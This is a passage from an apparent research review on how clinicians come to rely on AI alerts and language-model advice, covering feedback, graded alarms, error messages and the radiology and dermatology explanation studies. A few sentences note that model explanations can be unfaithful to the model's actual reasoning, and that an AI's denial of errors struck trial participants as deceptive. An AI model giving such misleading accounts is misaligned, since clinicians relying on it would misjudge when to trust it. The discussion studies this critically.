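An earlier study of lay people gives better evidence that the choices affected the judgements. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave the same task to 99 internet users and 170 psychology students. They randomly assigned some participants a tight drug budget that was still enough to treat everyone. These participants gave fewer doses to the patients labelled as less sensitive and rated the drug as less effective for them. The number of doses statistically accounted for the budget's effect on the ratings.

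However, when the drug was effective, internet users with a generous budget treated both groups about equally often but still rated the drug as more effective for the "sensitive" patients. The label seems to have influenced their judgement directly, as well as through the skewed evidence their choices produced.

These experiments may understate how well physicians learn. The disease was imaginary, the physicians had no other information about the patients, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible, because doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

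The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues also had to discover that a tool they had some reason to trust was wrong. The study did not test a tool that improved, so it does not show whether clinicians would discover that a tool they distrust has become reliable, which recovery requires. The same process could plausibly apply there, since a doctor who thinks sepsis warnings are worthless will rarely act on them and so will see few patients improve because of them.

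### How much does outcome feedback change reliance?

Feedback has worked better in simpler tasks. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of feedback and explanations. The 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, then judged the same couples again with an AI's prediction. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

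Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in the original experiment (800 people) and in the same researchers' replication (711 people from a different recruitment site). Explanations had a smaller effect that was not robust. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment.

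The extra reliance improved accuracy only slightly, and in the replication the improvement could have been due to chance. Feedback also raised the share of estimates that went beyond the AI's from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from the AI's from 3.2% to 6.6%. Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gain to both changes, but their regression implies that errors kept shrinking until the weight of advice reached about 2, so going somewhat beyond the AI's estimate was probably not the main problem.

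When participants had followed the AI and then learned that their first estimate had been better, they relied on the AI less for the next couple. On average, though, feedback increased reliance, which was reasonable because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants. The same kind of feedback should reduce compliance with a tool whose alerts are 92% false.

People can also learn quickly which of an AI's outputs to believe. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right in each of 50 trials. They saw only the AI's confidence, and after each judgment they were told whether the AI had been right. With ordinary confidence scores, participants judged correctly in 62% of the first ten trials and 86% of the last ten. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants had not learned to use the scores well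 by the later trials. Even in that condition, someone who used the scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, so the scores were far more informative than most hospital alerts.

People often don't revise their opinion of an AI after a single piece of feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly learned whether an AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67% of 7,200 trials, the estimate did not change. It was more likely to change when the result was surprising, and the changes people made were close to what ideal statistical reasoning would imply. Some people may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider used to record their estimates. Even so, a clinician who occasionally hears that an alert was true may need several such surprises before reconsidering.

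Without feedback, people may not learn at all. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received AI recommendations but no explicit feedback, and on average they showed no learning over time.

### What feedback can clinicians get, and when?

In all these experiments with feedback, people learned the outcome within seconds, even when they disregarded the AI. Clinicians will rarely get feedback this fast and complete. The delays below are rough estimates.

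| Feedback | Usual delay | Covers ignored alerts? | Covers silences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the patient or sensor | Seconds to minutes | No | No |
| Tests ordered because of the alert | Hours to days | No | No |
| A message about what happened to the patient after an ignored alert | Days to weeks | Yes | No |
| Expert review of a random sample of alerts | Weeks | Yes | No |
| A ward report on true alerts, false alerts and missed cases | One to several months | Yes | Yes |
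| Cancers that appear after a normal screening result | Months to two years or more | Yes | Yes |

Nurses already get the fastest kind of feedback whenever they answer a bedside alarm. Feedback on a sepsis warning takes longer, because blood cultures often need a day or two to show bacteria, and laboratories commonly wait about five days before calling a culture negative. By then the patient may be on another ward, so someone has to send the result back to the clinician who saw the warning.

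Clinicians' own judgment of whether an alert is true is a poor substitute for the outcome. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians in Japan correctly judged whether to trust a diagnostic AI in 61.5% of 200 cases. If clinicians judged the screening tool's alerts with that accuracy, and were equally accurate on true and false alerts, they would judge 40% of the old tool's alerts to be true and 49% of the new tool's. A rise from 8% to 48% in the share of true alerts would look like a rise of nine percentage points.

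Ward reports are probably the most useful kind of feedback for rare alerts, because they pool everyone's experience. The new tool gives about 19 alerts per 1,000 patients. If 20 clinicians share them, each sees about one and can conclude almost nothing. A reviewer who follows up all 19 would find about 9 true alerts (47%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 71%), which is enough to rule out the old tool's 8%. A ward that admits 250 patients a month would need four months to collect this evidence.

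Such a report avoids selective checking only if it includes the alerts that clinicians ignored. Finding missed cases also requires reviewing patients who had no alert. Reviewers must look for evidence that a treated patient had the condition, such as a positive blood culture, or they too will count some successful warnings as false.

Feedback takes longest for image-reading aids. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of an AI's mark, further imaging and a biopsy can show within weeks whether the mark was right. But if the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer, it may not be found until the next screening round, two years later in many programmes. By then the hospital may be using a newer version of the software, and the feedback will be about the old one.

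## Which changes to an alert restore warranted reliance?

Clinicians learn slowly from experience that a tool has improved, so a hospital may try to change their response directly by altering what an alert shows, when it appears or what message comes with it. But more reliance isn't always better. Suppose clinicians answer a random half of a tool's alerts, and a change then leads them to answer 75% of the true ones. The change is selective if they now answer fewer of the false alerts, say 25%, and works across the board if they answer 75% of those too.

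| Per 100 alerts | Better tool (48 true): true and false alerts answered | Old tool (8 true): true and false alerts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 and 26 | 4 and 46 |
| After an across-the-board change | 36 and 39 | 6 and 69 |
| After a selective change | 36 and 13 | 6 and 23 |

With the better tool, the across-the-board change leads clinicians to catch 12 more true alerts and make 13 more wasted checks, which is usually worth it. With the old tool, they catch 2 more true alerts and make 23 more wasted checks. Clinicians' trust ratings could rise equally with either tool. A change that increases reliance equally on a good tool and a bad one is a failure of calibration, because the increase doesn't depend on how often the tool is right and helps only if the tool is accurate enough to warrant it.

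### Graded alerts in the laboratory

A graded alert, which psychologists call a likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is, for instance with a red light for "likely" and a yellow one for "possible". Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested the idea in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* on 44 master's students, using the same kind of simulated chemical plant as Manzey's earlier experiments. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each version of the control system gave 68 alerts, 43% of them true, and the versions differed only in the colours.

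One group saw a red light for all 68. A second group saw 16 red lights (88% true) and 52 yellow ones (29% true). For a third group, the system split those 52 into 18 amber (50% true) and 34 yellow (18% true). After a practice block with feedback, the experimenters told all the students how often each colour was right. The students then decided which containers to repair while doing mental arithmetic, with no information about the containers except the lights.

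The students with one colour answered 38 of the 68 alerts. Those with two colours answered all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. Those with three answered all the red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and 1 of the 34 yellow ones. Since the students couldn't tell alerts of the same colour apart, we can estimate what these choices achieved.

| Alert colours | Alerts answered | Faults repaired | Needless repairs | Faults ignored | Fewest errors possible |
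|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 38 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 29 |
| Red, yellow | 28 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 17 |
| Red, amber, yellow | 29 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17 |

Each added colour significantly reduced the measured number of wrong decisions. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Neither the number of missed faults nor the total response rate differed significantly, so the colours mainly changed which alerts the students answered.

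The third colour is less useful than it looks. The scoring penalized a needless repair as much as a missed fault, so the best strategy was to answer alerts that were true more than half the time. A perfect player would have made 17 errors with either graded system. With two colours, students wasted effort answering some of the yellow lights, whereas with three they hesitated mostly over the amber ones, where answering and ignoring were equally good. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated the yellow lights as green, in which case a plain red light with a stricter threshold might work just as well.

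Graded alerts can also make people miss more faults. In an earlier experiment with the same task, students answered about 70% of one-colour alerts, compared with 99% of red and 31% of yellow ones. These rates imply that, per 68 alerts, needless repairs fell from about 27 to 13, while ignored faults rose from about 9 to between 10 and 11. Yet students trusted the graded system more and performed better overall with it (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*). They did best when they could check alerts against the raw data.

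On a ward, those extra misses could outweigh everything else. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, a yellow light that is right 18% of the time is well worth answering, and a nurse who takes "low probability" to mean "safe to ignore" would make a serious mistake. A hospital could avoid this by grading alerts by how urgently someone should check the patient, which reflects both the probability of a problem and the harm of missing it.

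### Graded alerts in hospitals, and compulsion

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between alert grades in a hospital. In 2024, prescription-checking software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions at three levels. Tang and colleagues counted a prescription as intercepted if the doctor did not issue it after the alert.

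| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The 96.9% figure is almost no evidence about trust, because doctors could not issue these prescriptions without revising them. Compulsion therefore probably explains most of the 43-percentage-point gap between warnings and mandatory alerts.

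The 53-point gap between reminders and warnings is harder to interpret, because doctors could override both. Some doctors may have changed the prescription to avoid writing a reason. The levels probably also covered different problems. Doctors withheld 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. If most of the diagnosis alerts were reminders, the type of problem could explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues left the alert level out of their adjusted analysis, so the study can't separate these causes. But general trust in the software can't explain the gap, because doctors at the same hospital were using the same system.

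A high interception rate also doesn't show that the alerts were justified. When pharmacists were online, they reviewed warnings for which the doctor had written a reason for overriding them. They approved 868 of the 1,089 prescriptions they decided on (80%). Most of the doctors' reasons were therefore probably sound, and a mandatory alert would have blocked many acceptable prescriptions. The pharmacists may have approved some too readily, since the software issued a prescription automatically if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. They also saw only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions.

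One change at the hospital did produce alerts that doctors heeded. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosing rule for children's use of mometasone furoate, a steroid nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors withheld 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March and 40% in May. Over the year, they withheld 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. If that rate held in May, they withheld about 24% of the other flagged prescriptions that month, hardly more than in March. Doctors evidently responded to a specific alert about an error that was easy to correct, but this did not make them noticeably more responsive to other alerts.

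An older study gives better evidence on grading alerts by severity without forcing prescribers to comply. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 drug interaction alerts at two US academic hospitals. Both hospitals used the same checking service, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity, and it blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones. Prescribers there accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, though this difference again mainly reflects the block.

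The moderately severe alerts are more informative because the block did not apply to them. Prescribers accepted 29% of these at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the ungraded hospital. But other differences between the hospitals could have contributed to this gap, and compliance rates don't show whether accepting more alerts helped patients. Prescribers at the ungraded hospital also accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they could evidently tell some of them apart without the grades.

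Grading alerts by severity sometimes makes little difference when clinicians aren't forced to respond. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. Doctors often overrode an alert if the patient had already taken the drug, which may be sound judgement that a severity grade doesn't account for.

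### Telling clinicians how often an alert is true

A hospital could tell clinicians how often an alert is true, so that they would not have to learn this from experience, which could take years for rare drug alerts. The information could also change what they should do. If a miss is ten times as bad as a check, clinicians should answer an alert when its chance of being true is above 10%. If they are told that this chance has risen from 8% to 48%, they should switch from ignoring the alerts to answering them all.

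A single accuracy figure for a whole system affects reliance on all its alerts alike, because it can't help clinicians choose between one alert and another. It can even mislead them. In the San Francisco ICUs, most heart-rhythm alarms were false but most ventricular fibrillation alarms were true, so a nurse who applied the average to every alarm would take fibrillation alarms far too lightly. Giving a separate figure for each type of alarm would make disclosure selective, which would make it a form of grading.

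The figures also have to be local, because alerts from the same Epic sepsis model were correct twice as often at some health systems as at others.

People who know the figure don't always act on it well. The students in Wiczorek's one-colour group knew that 43% of the alerts were true. They would have lost the fewest points by ignoring every alert, but they answered more than half. The students in Manzey's earlier experiment also knew the exact figures, and many still answered some alerts and skipped others. Students in both experiments had seen 100 outcomes before they learned the figures, so neither experiment isolates the effect of telling people the figures.

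People may also trust what they see for themselves more than what they are told. Pareek and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust, regardless of the accuracy the experimenters had stated. A clinician who remembers years of false alarms may therefore discount an announcement that the tool is now reliable. A hospital could make the claim easier to believe by listing recent alerts with their confirmed outcomes, including alerts that staff ignored.

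### Withholding alerts when the model is unsure

Software can also withhold an alert when its prediction is uncertain. The remaining alerts are then true more often, so clinicians are justified in responding to a larger share of them. However, the software also withholds some true alerts.

Hiding the 34 yellow lights in Wiczorek's three-colour system would have raised the share of visible alerts that were true from 43% to about 68%, but 7 of the 30 faulty containers would have passed without any alert, instead of 1. The students ignored nearly all of the yellow lights, so hiding them would have made almost no difference to the outcome, but it would matter much more to someone who could check the containers.

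A prediction can also be uncertain when the patient's risk is high. A sepsis model's prediction might be uncertain because the patient has had few blood tests, or because the training data included few similar patients. If such gaps are more common in one group of patients, that group loses more of its true alerts.

In this example, two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 10 patients in each group have the condition. The old screening tool gives 9 true alerts and 99 false ones in each group. The hospital then withholds uncertain alerts. The numbers of withheld alerts below are invented to show how unequal records could affect the result.

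| | Patients with full records | Patients with sparse records |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts withheld | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| False alerts withheld | 60 of 99 | 80 of 99 |
| Share of remaining alerts that are true | 17% | 21% |
| Patients with the condition who trigger an alert | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Patients without an alert who have the condition | 2 of 953 (0.2%) | 5 of 976 (0.5%) |

Clinicians would see the alerts improve in both groups, and slightly more in the group with sparse records. But half of the patients in that group who had the condition would get no alert. A hospital that compared only the two groups' positive predictive values would conclude that the tool served both about equally well.

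Many of the withheld alerts would also have been worth answering. Of the 84 alerts withheld in the group with sparse records, 4 (4.8%) were true. If missing a true alert is 100 times as bad as making a check, alerts are worth answering when more than 1% of them are true.

Withholding alerts could still help both groups if clinicians had been ignoring nearly all of them. If clinicians answered 10% of alerts before the change and 50% after it, they would be expected to answer alerts for 4 patients with the condition, up from 0.9, in the group with full records, and for 2.5, up from 0.9, in the other. The gap between the groups would grow. The benefit depends on clinicians answering a larger share of alerts, and the hospital clean-ups of drug alerts mostly failed to show that they do.

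If the software shows no alert both when it predicts low risk and when it makes no prediction, staff can't tell which patients still need checking. A hospital can reduce this danger by showing when the model made no prediction, for example with a grey mark on the patient list that doesn't interrupt anyone. Staff would then know not to take the missing alert as reassurance.

### Messages after an error

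Some designers have tried to repair trust by having the system apologize after an error, explain the cause or announce that engineers have fixed the problem. Researchers have mostly measured how people feel about these messages. For example, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people whether they preferred rote, explanatory or empathic apologies from chatbots. People may like an apology without it changing how much they rely on the next answer.

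Pareek and colleagues tested four messages in their experiment with shapes and animals, in which the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% and then returned to 80%. Before the final phase, one group saw no message and each of the others read one. The four messages were an apology from the AI, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better and an announcement that its underlying model had been updated. The experimenters added a six-second delay to make the update more believable. Thirty people per task read each message.

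All the groups then saw equally accurate identifications, but their trust differed. The differences below are in points on the 7-point scale, adjusted for earlier trust, and come from the researchers' published comparisons between messages.

| Message | Trust compared with no message: shapes | Trust compared with no message: animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
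| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

In Pareek and colleagues' study, only the update did significantly better than no message, though the apology did significantly better than the denial. Some participants found the AI's regret persuasive, while others pointed out that an AI has no feelings. Many who read the denial had seen the errors and thought the AI was being deceptive. One person distrusted the promise because they had assumed the AI was already doing its best.

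The update message raised trust above its level in the first phase, although the AI was no more accurate than in that phase. Part of this increase was reasonable, because someone who believes the model has changed can disregard the old errors and judge the new model on its own 80% accuracy.

But the experiment had no group that read about an update while the AI stayed at 20%, so we can't tell whether the message makes people trust only a good system or any system. Participants could notice when the AI misidentified a familiar animal, whereas a doctor who reads that a sepsis model has been updated may have no similar way to spot errors for weeks.

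Pareek and colleagues also report the messages' effects only on trust ratings. They recorded whether participants agreed with the AI about unfamiliar shapes and animals, but they don't report whether agreement differed between the messages. An increase in agreement would be selective only if it were larger when the AI was right, and participants could hardly tell when it was right about shapes they had never seen before.

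Explaining an error might be more useful than apologizing for it, because an explanation can help people anticipate the next error. Han and Ko (2025) tested this in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* with 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds. Participants received imaginary investment advice in three rounds, some from an AI and some from a human expert. In the second round, about two-thirds received bad advice and saw their fund lose money. Half of this group then read an explanation of the causes (such as a decline in biotech shares), the system's limits and how to interpret later advice.

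| Group | Trust in round 1 (out of 7) | Trust in round 3 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

In Han and Ko's study, trust had recovered about as well without an explanation as with one by the third round. They nevertheless conclude that explanations repair trust, because the change in trust over the three rounds differed significantly between the two groups that saw an error. But these groups started and ended at almost the same level, so the difference must come mainly from the second round. If participants rated their trust in that round before they read the explanation, as the described procedure suggests, the explanation can't have caused the difference.

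Han and Ko measured reliance only by asking people whether they intended to keep using the advice, so their results can't show whether the explanation helped anyone reject bad advice. Testing that would require further errors, some of the kind the explanation warned about and some of other kinds. A useful explanation should make people more sceptical of advice where the warning applies without making them doubt everything else.

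Unlike these messages, a confidence score changes from case to case, as a graded alert does. It was one of the three strategies Martell and colleagues compared after an error. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to use such scores well when they got feedback, so the scores can make reliance selective. Inaccurate scores can also do harm, since people in Dhuliawala's experiments kept betting less after a few confident errors.

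A message that raises trust may change the wrong behaviour. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who trusted an alarm system more were somewhat more likely to rely on its green "let pass" signals (correlation 0.31), but their trust was not related to how often they complied with its alarms. If clinicians behave the same way, a reassuring message could lead them to check less often on patients who have triggered no alerts, while they ignore as many alerts as before.

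## What do explanations from language models do to clinicians' reliance?

Unlike a bedside alarm, a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can give reasons for its advice. It can write a paragraph on why a patient probably has pneumonia, and a doctor can compare those reasons with the patient's record. In principle, doctors should then rely on the model selectively, following its advice only when its reasons hold up. But a well-written explanation could also make every answer more convincing, including the wrong ones.

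Physicians want reasons from language models. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), their scepticism often comes from not seeing how the model got the evidence for its conclusion.

### Sound explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is sound if its reasons are true and support the answer, and faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and cites a fever and a shadow on the chest X-ray. A doctor can check soundness by looking at the chart and the X-ray. Checking faithfulness takes an experiment, such as deleting the shadow from the model's input and asking again. If the diagnosis doesn't change, the shadow may have mattered less than the explanation implies.

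For the patient at hand, an explanation's soundness matters more than its faithfulness. But an unfaithful explanation can interfere with calibrated trust even when the diagnosis is right, because a doctor who wrongly believes that the model relies on X-rays will trust it in the wrong cases with later patients.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found explanations unfaithful to the model's decision, and so of little help in verifying its reasoning. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one AI model diagnosed skin images, and then GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote reasons for the diagnosis. These explanations could not be faithful because GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis, and it wrote reasons for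 wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterward, because the model builds on that text when it writes the answer. The reasoning can still leave out whatever influenced the answer most.

AI explanations disappointed before language models too. They were often pictures, such as heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. In a 2023 trial in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with AI advice, some of it systematically biased. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Written explanations are easier to check than heat maps, so there was some reason to hope they would do better.

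### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

Spitzer's experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, is the main evidence that written reasoning helps. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis for each case. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

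The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, so its leading diagnosis was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases in the plain format, 7 in the list format and 4 in the reasoning format. The table gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points, 95% confidence interval) |
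|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. This holds when reasoning is compared with the list but not with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as rarely when it came without reasoning as when it came with it. Reasoning may still have helped those who rejected a wrong diagnosis to find the right one, but that can't be determined from how often they followed the advice.

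The reasoning group scored 7.2 points higher overall than the plain-diagnosis group, partly because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That case is worth 5 points, and radiologists followed about 90% of the right diagnoses, so it could account for up to 4.5 points of the lead. The lead remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Judging by the percentages, there were only eight of these, and radiologists scored at least 90% on them with any format, which left little room for improvement.

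The radiologists also don't seem to have cared much whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was correct. They may have recognized the right diagnosis as soon as they read it and paid little attention to the argument.

Of the formats, the list of five diagnoses did the most harm when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the leading diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. The list was also wrong in more cases than the other formats were, and its extra errors may have been in cases that were harder to judge and would have misled radiologists in any format.

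### Skin images and GPT-4V's explanations

*Nature Medicine* published the study by Xu and colleagues in August 2026. The trade publication DHInsights concluded from the study that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations (*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). The clearest harm was to people without medical training.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or GPT-4V's written explanation.

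| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. By these figures, they are more accurate with the explanation than with the plain diagnosis only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanation raised their average accuracy more than any other format did.

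The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing diagnoses for 12 images of various skin diseases. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time. The AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and GPT-4V's explanation raised it by 17.7.

In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. On average they did, but the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4).

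When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, though Xu and colleagues interpret the result as resilience. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. The study would have tested resilience better if it had reported how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer's study did.

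The researchers also counted participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only on images the AI got right. Medical students were deferential more often than physicians. But participants could also meet this definition because they lacked skill. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong, and so might well count as deferential.

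One clear benefit of GPT-4V's explanations was that physicians had a better sense of when they were likely to be wrong, and so when to refer a patient to a specialist. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. In lay people, the explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

### Why the two studies differ

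Compared with a plain diagnosis, written reasons raised physicians' accuracy by 7.2 points in Spitzer's study (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and lowered it by 8.1 points in Xu's. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a true benefit of one to four points would fit both intervals, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

If the results of the two studies really differ, the form of the explanation is a likely reason. Spitzer's radiologists read the reasoning that led GPT-4 to its diagnosis, and asking GPT-4 for that reasoning may have improved the diagnosis. In Xu's study the diagnosis was the same in every format, so the text could affect readers only by persuading them or through what they learned by checking it. Xu's experiment is therefore a cleaner test of whether explanations help people judge an answer, though Spitzer's is closer to how doctors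 use chatbots.

The readers' expertise also differed, and an explanation is useful only to someone who knows enough to check it. Spitzer's radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty. Xu's physicians averaged six years in practice and were diagnosing skin diseases, which most of them could not identify from a photograph.

Specialists may gain from explanations on skin images as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The explanations came from a system built for the purpose, not a general chatbot. With them, 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

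Errors were probably also easier to notice in the radiology cases, where a radiologist could compare GPT-4's claims with a written history as well as the scan. In the skin images, GPT-4V more often cited real but ambiguous features, such as a mole's two halves not quite matching, and rarely invented signs. This asymmetry is a recognized warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. A lay person looking at one of these would find GPT-4V's reason true even though its conclusion was wrong.

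Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does not explain the difference. Half of the participants in Xu's study did this. Spitzer's radiologists gave only one diagnosis per case, so none of them had to commit first, yet they rejected about 70% of the wrong AI diagnoses that came with reasoning.

Order may also affect deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly when GPT-4V's explanation came first. The share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when physicians judged first. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of roughly four people, and it depends on the doubtful measure of deference. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

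Judging first may also make advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may resist right advice as well as wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor's.

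### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In some trials, researchers have planted errors in a language model's advice, which lets them choose how often it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

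| Outcome over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages mix cases with right and wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points and the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 37. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger. But physicians who spotted an error may also have become wary of the right advice, in which case part of the drop came from the cases without errors.

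The trial had no group without AI, so the drop compares wrong advice with right advice, and some of it may be the loss of help that right advice would have given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

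A trial of ChatGPT-5.1 suggests that a warning can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, and the advice again contained errors for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

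The traffic light works like a graded alert, and it could make reliance selective if it turns red mainly for wrong advice. The overall score doesn't distinguish whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. The test may also have been easy, because the light averaged the ratings of three other language models, which had a good chance of catching errors that people had planted. Those models could miss a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar text may share the same misconception.

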